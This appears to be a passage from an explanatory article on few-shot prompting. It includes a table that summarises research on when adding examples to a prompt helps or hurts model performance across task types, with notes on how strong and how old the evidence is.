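Nearly all of these comparisons use tasks with one correct answer. Researchers have not run similar tests on open-ended tasks like the trip adviser's, so anyone writing such a prompt has to reason by analogy. The visa rule resembles a codebook definition because it fits in one sentence. The tone of a company's travel advice is more like the boundary between promises and empty talk.

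The table lists what an author can expect from adding examples to a prompt with clear instructions. "Older" marks results from models that stronger ones have since replaced. Most of the evidence is older in this sense, including the codebook study, which used GPT 5.4, a model from March 2026.

| Condition | Expected effect of adding examples | Strength of the evidence | Age of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
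| Multi-step mathematics, capable instruction-tuned model | None, or a small loss | Fairly strong: two benchmarks and many open models (Cheng and colleagues) | Older |
| Multi-step mathematics, weak model | Gain | Moderate: a few models on the same benchmarks | Older |
| Reasoning model, full worked solutions as examples | Loss | Moderate: five open models, with prompt length as a possible cause | Older |
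| A program needs one exact form of answer that the model doesn't produce unprompted | Large gain, often from one or two examples | Strong for weak models, moderate for others | Older |
| Familiar categories, capable model | Anything from a small gain to a large loss, depending on the model | Weak: one dataset with 200 articles (Dwivedi and Soni) and a broader test of one model (Krazius and colleagues) | Older |
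| Familiar concept with a local boundary, such as promises | Large gain, even with full written definitions | Moderate: one codebook, four models (Çelebi and Penczynski) | Older, but from 2026 |
| Technical categories that the model has to learn | Large gain with a one-line description, little once the definitions are complete | Moderate: two codebooks, four models | Older, but from 2026 |
| A rule that words can't pin down | Gain, up to at least 32 examples | Moderate: consistent over nine models, but mostly on an artificial task (Matsutani and colleagues) | Mixed, including GPT-6.1 Terra |
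| Many categories, dozens to thousands of examples | Continued gain for models that handle long prompts well | Moderate: many datasets (Bertsch and colleagues) | Older |
| Few categories, more than about 20 examples | Level or slowly falling | Moderate: seven models, one kind of text (Tang and colleagues) | Older |
| Inputs that differ from the examples | Large loss for small models, little or none for the largest | Moderate: the reworded film reviews of Qiu and colleagues | Mixed |
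| Open-ended writing where variety matters | Less variety if the examples are conventional | Weak: mainly base models and metaphors | Older |
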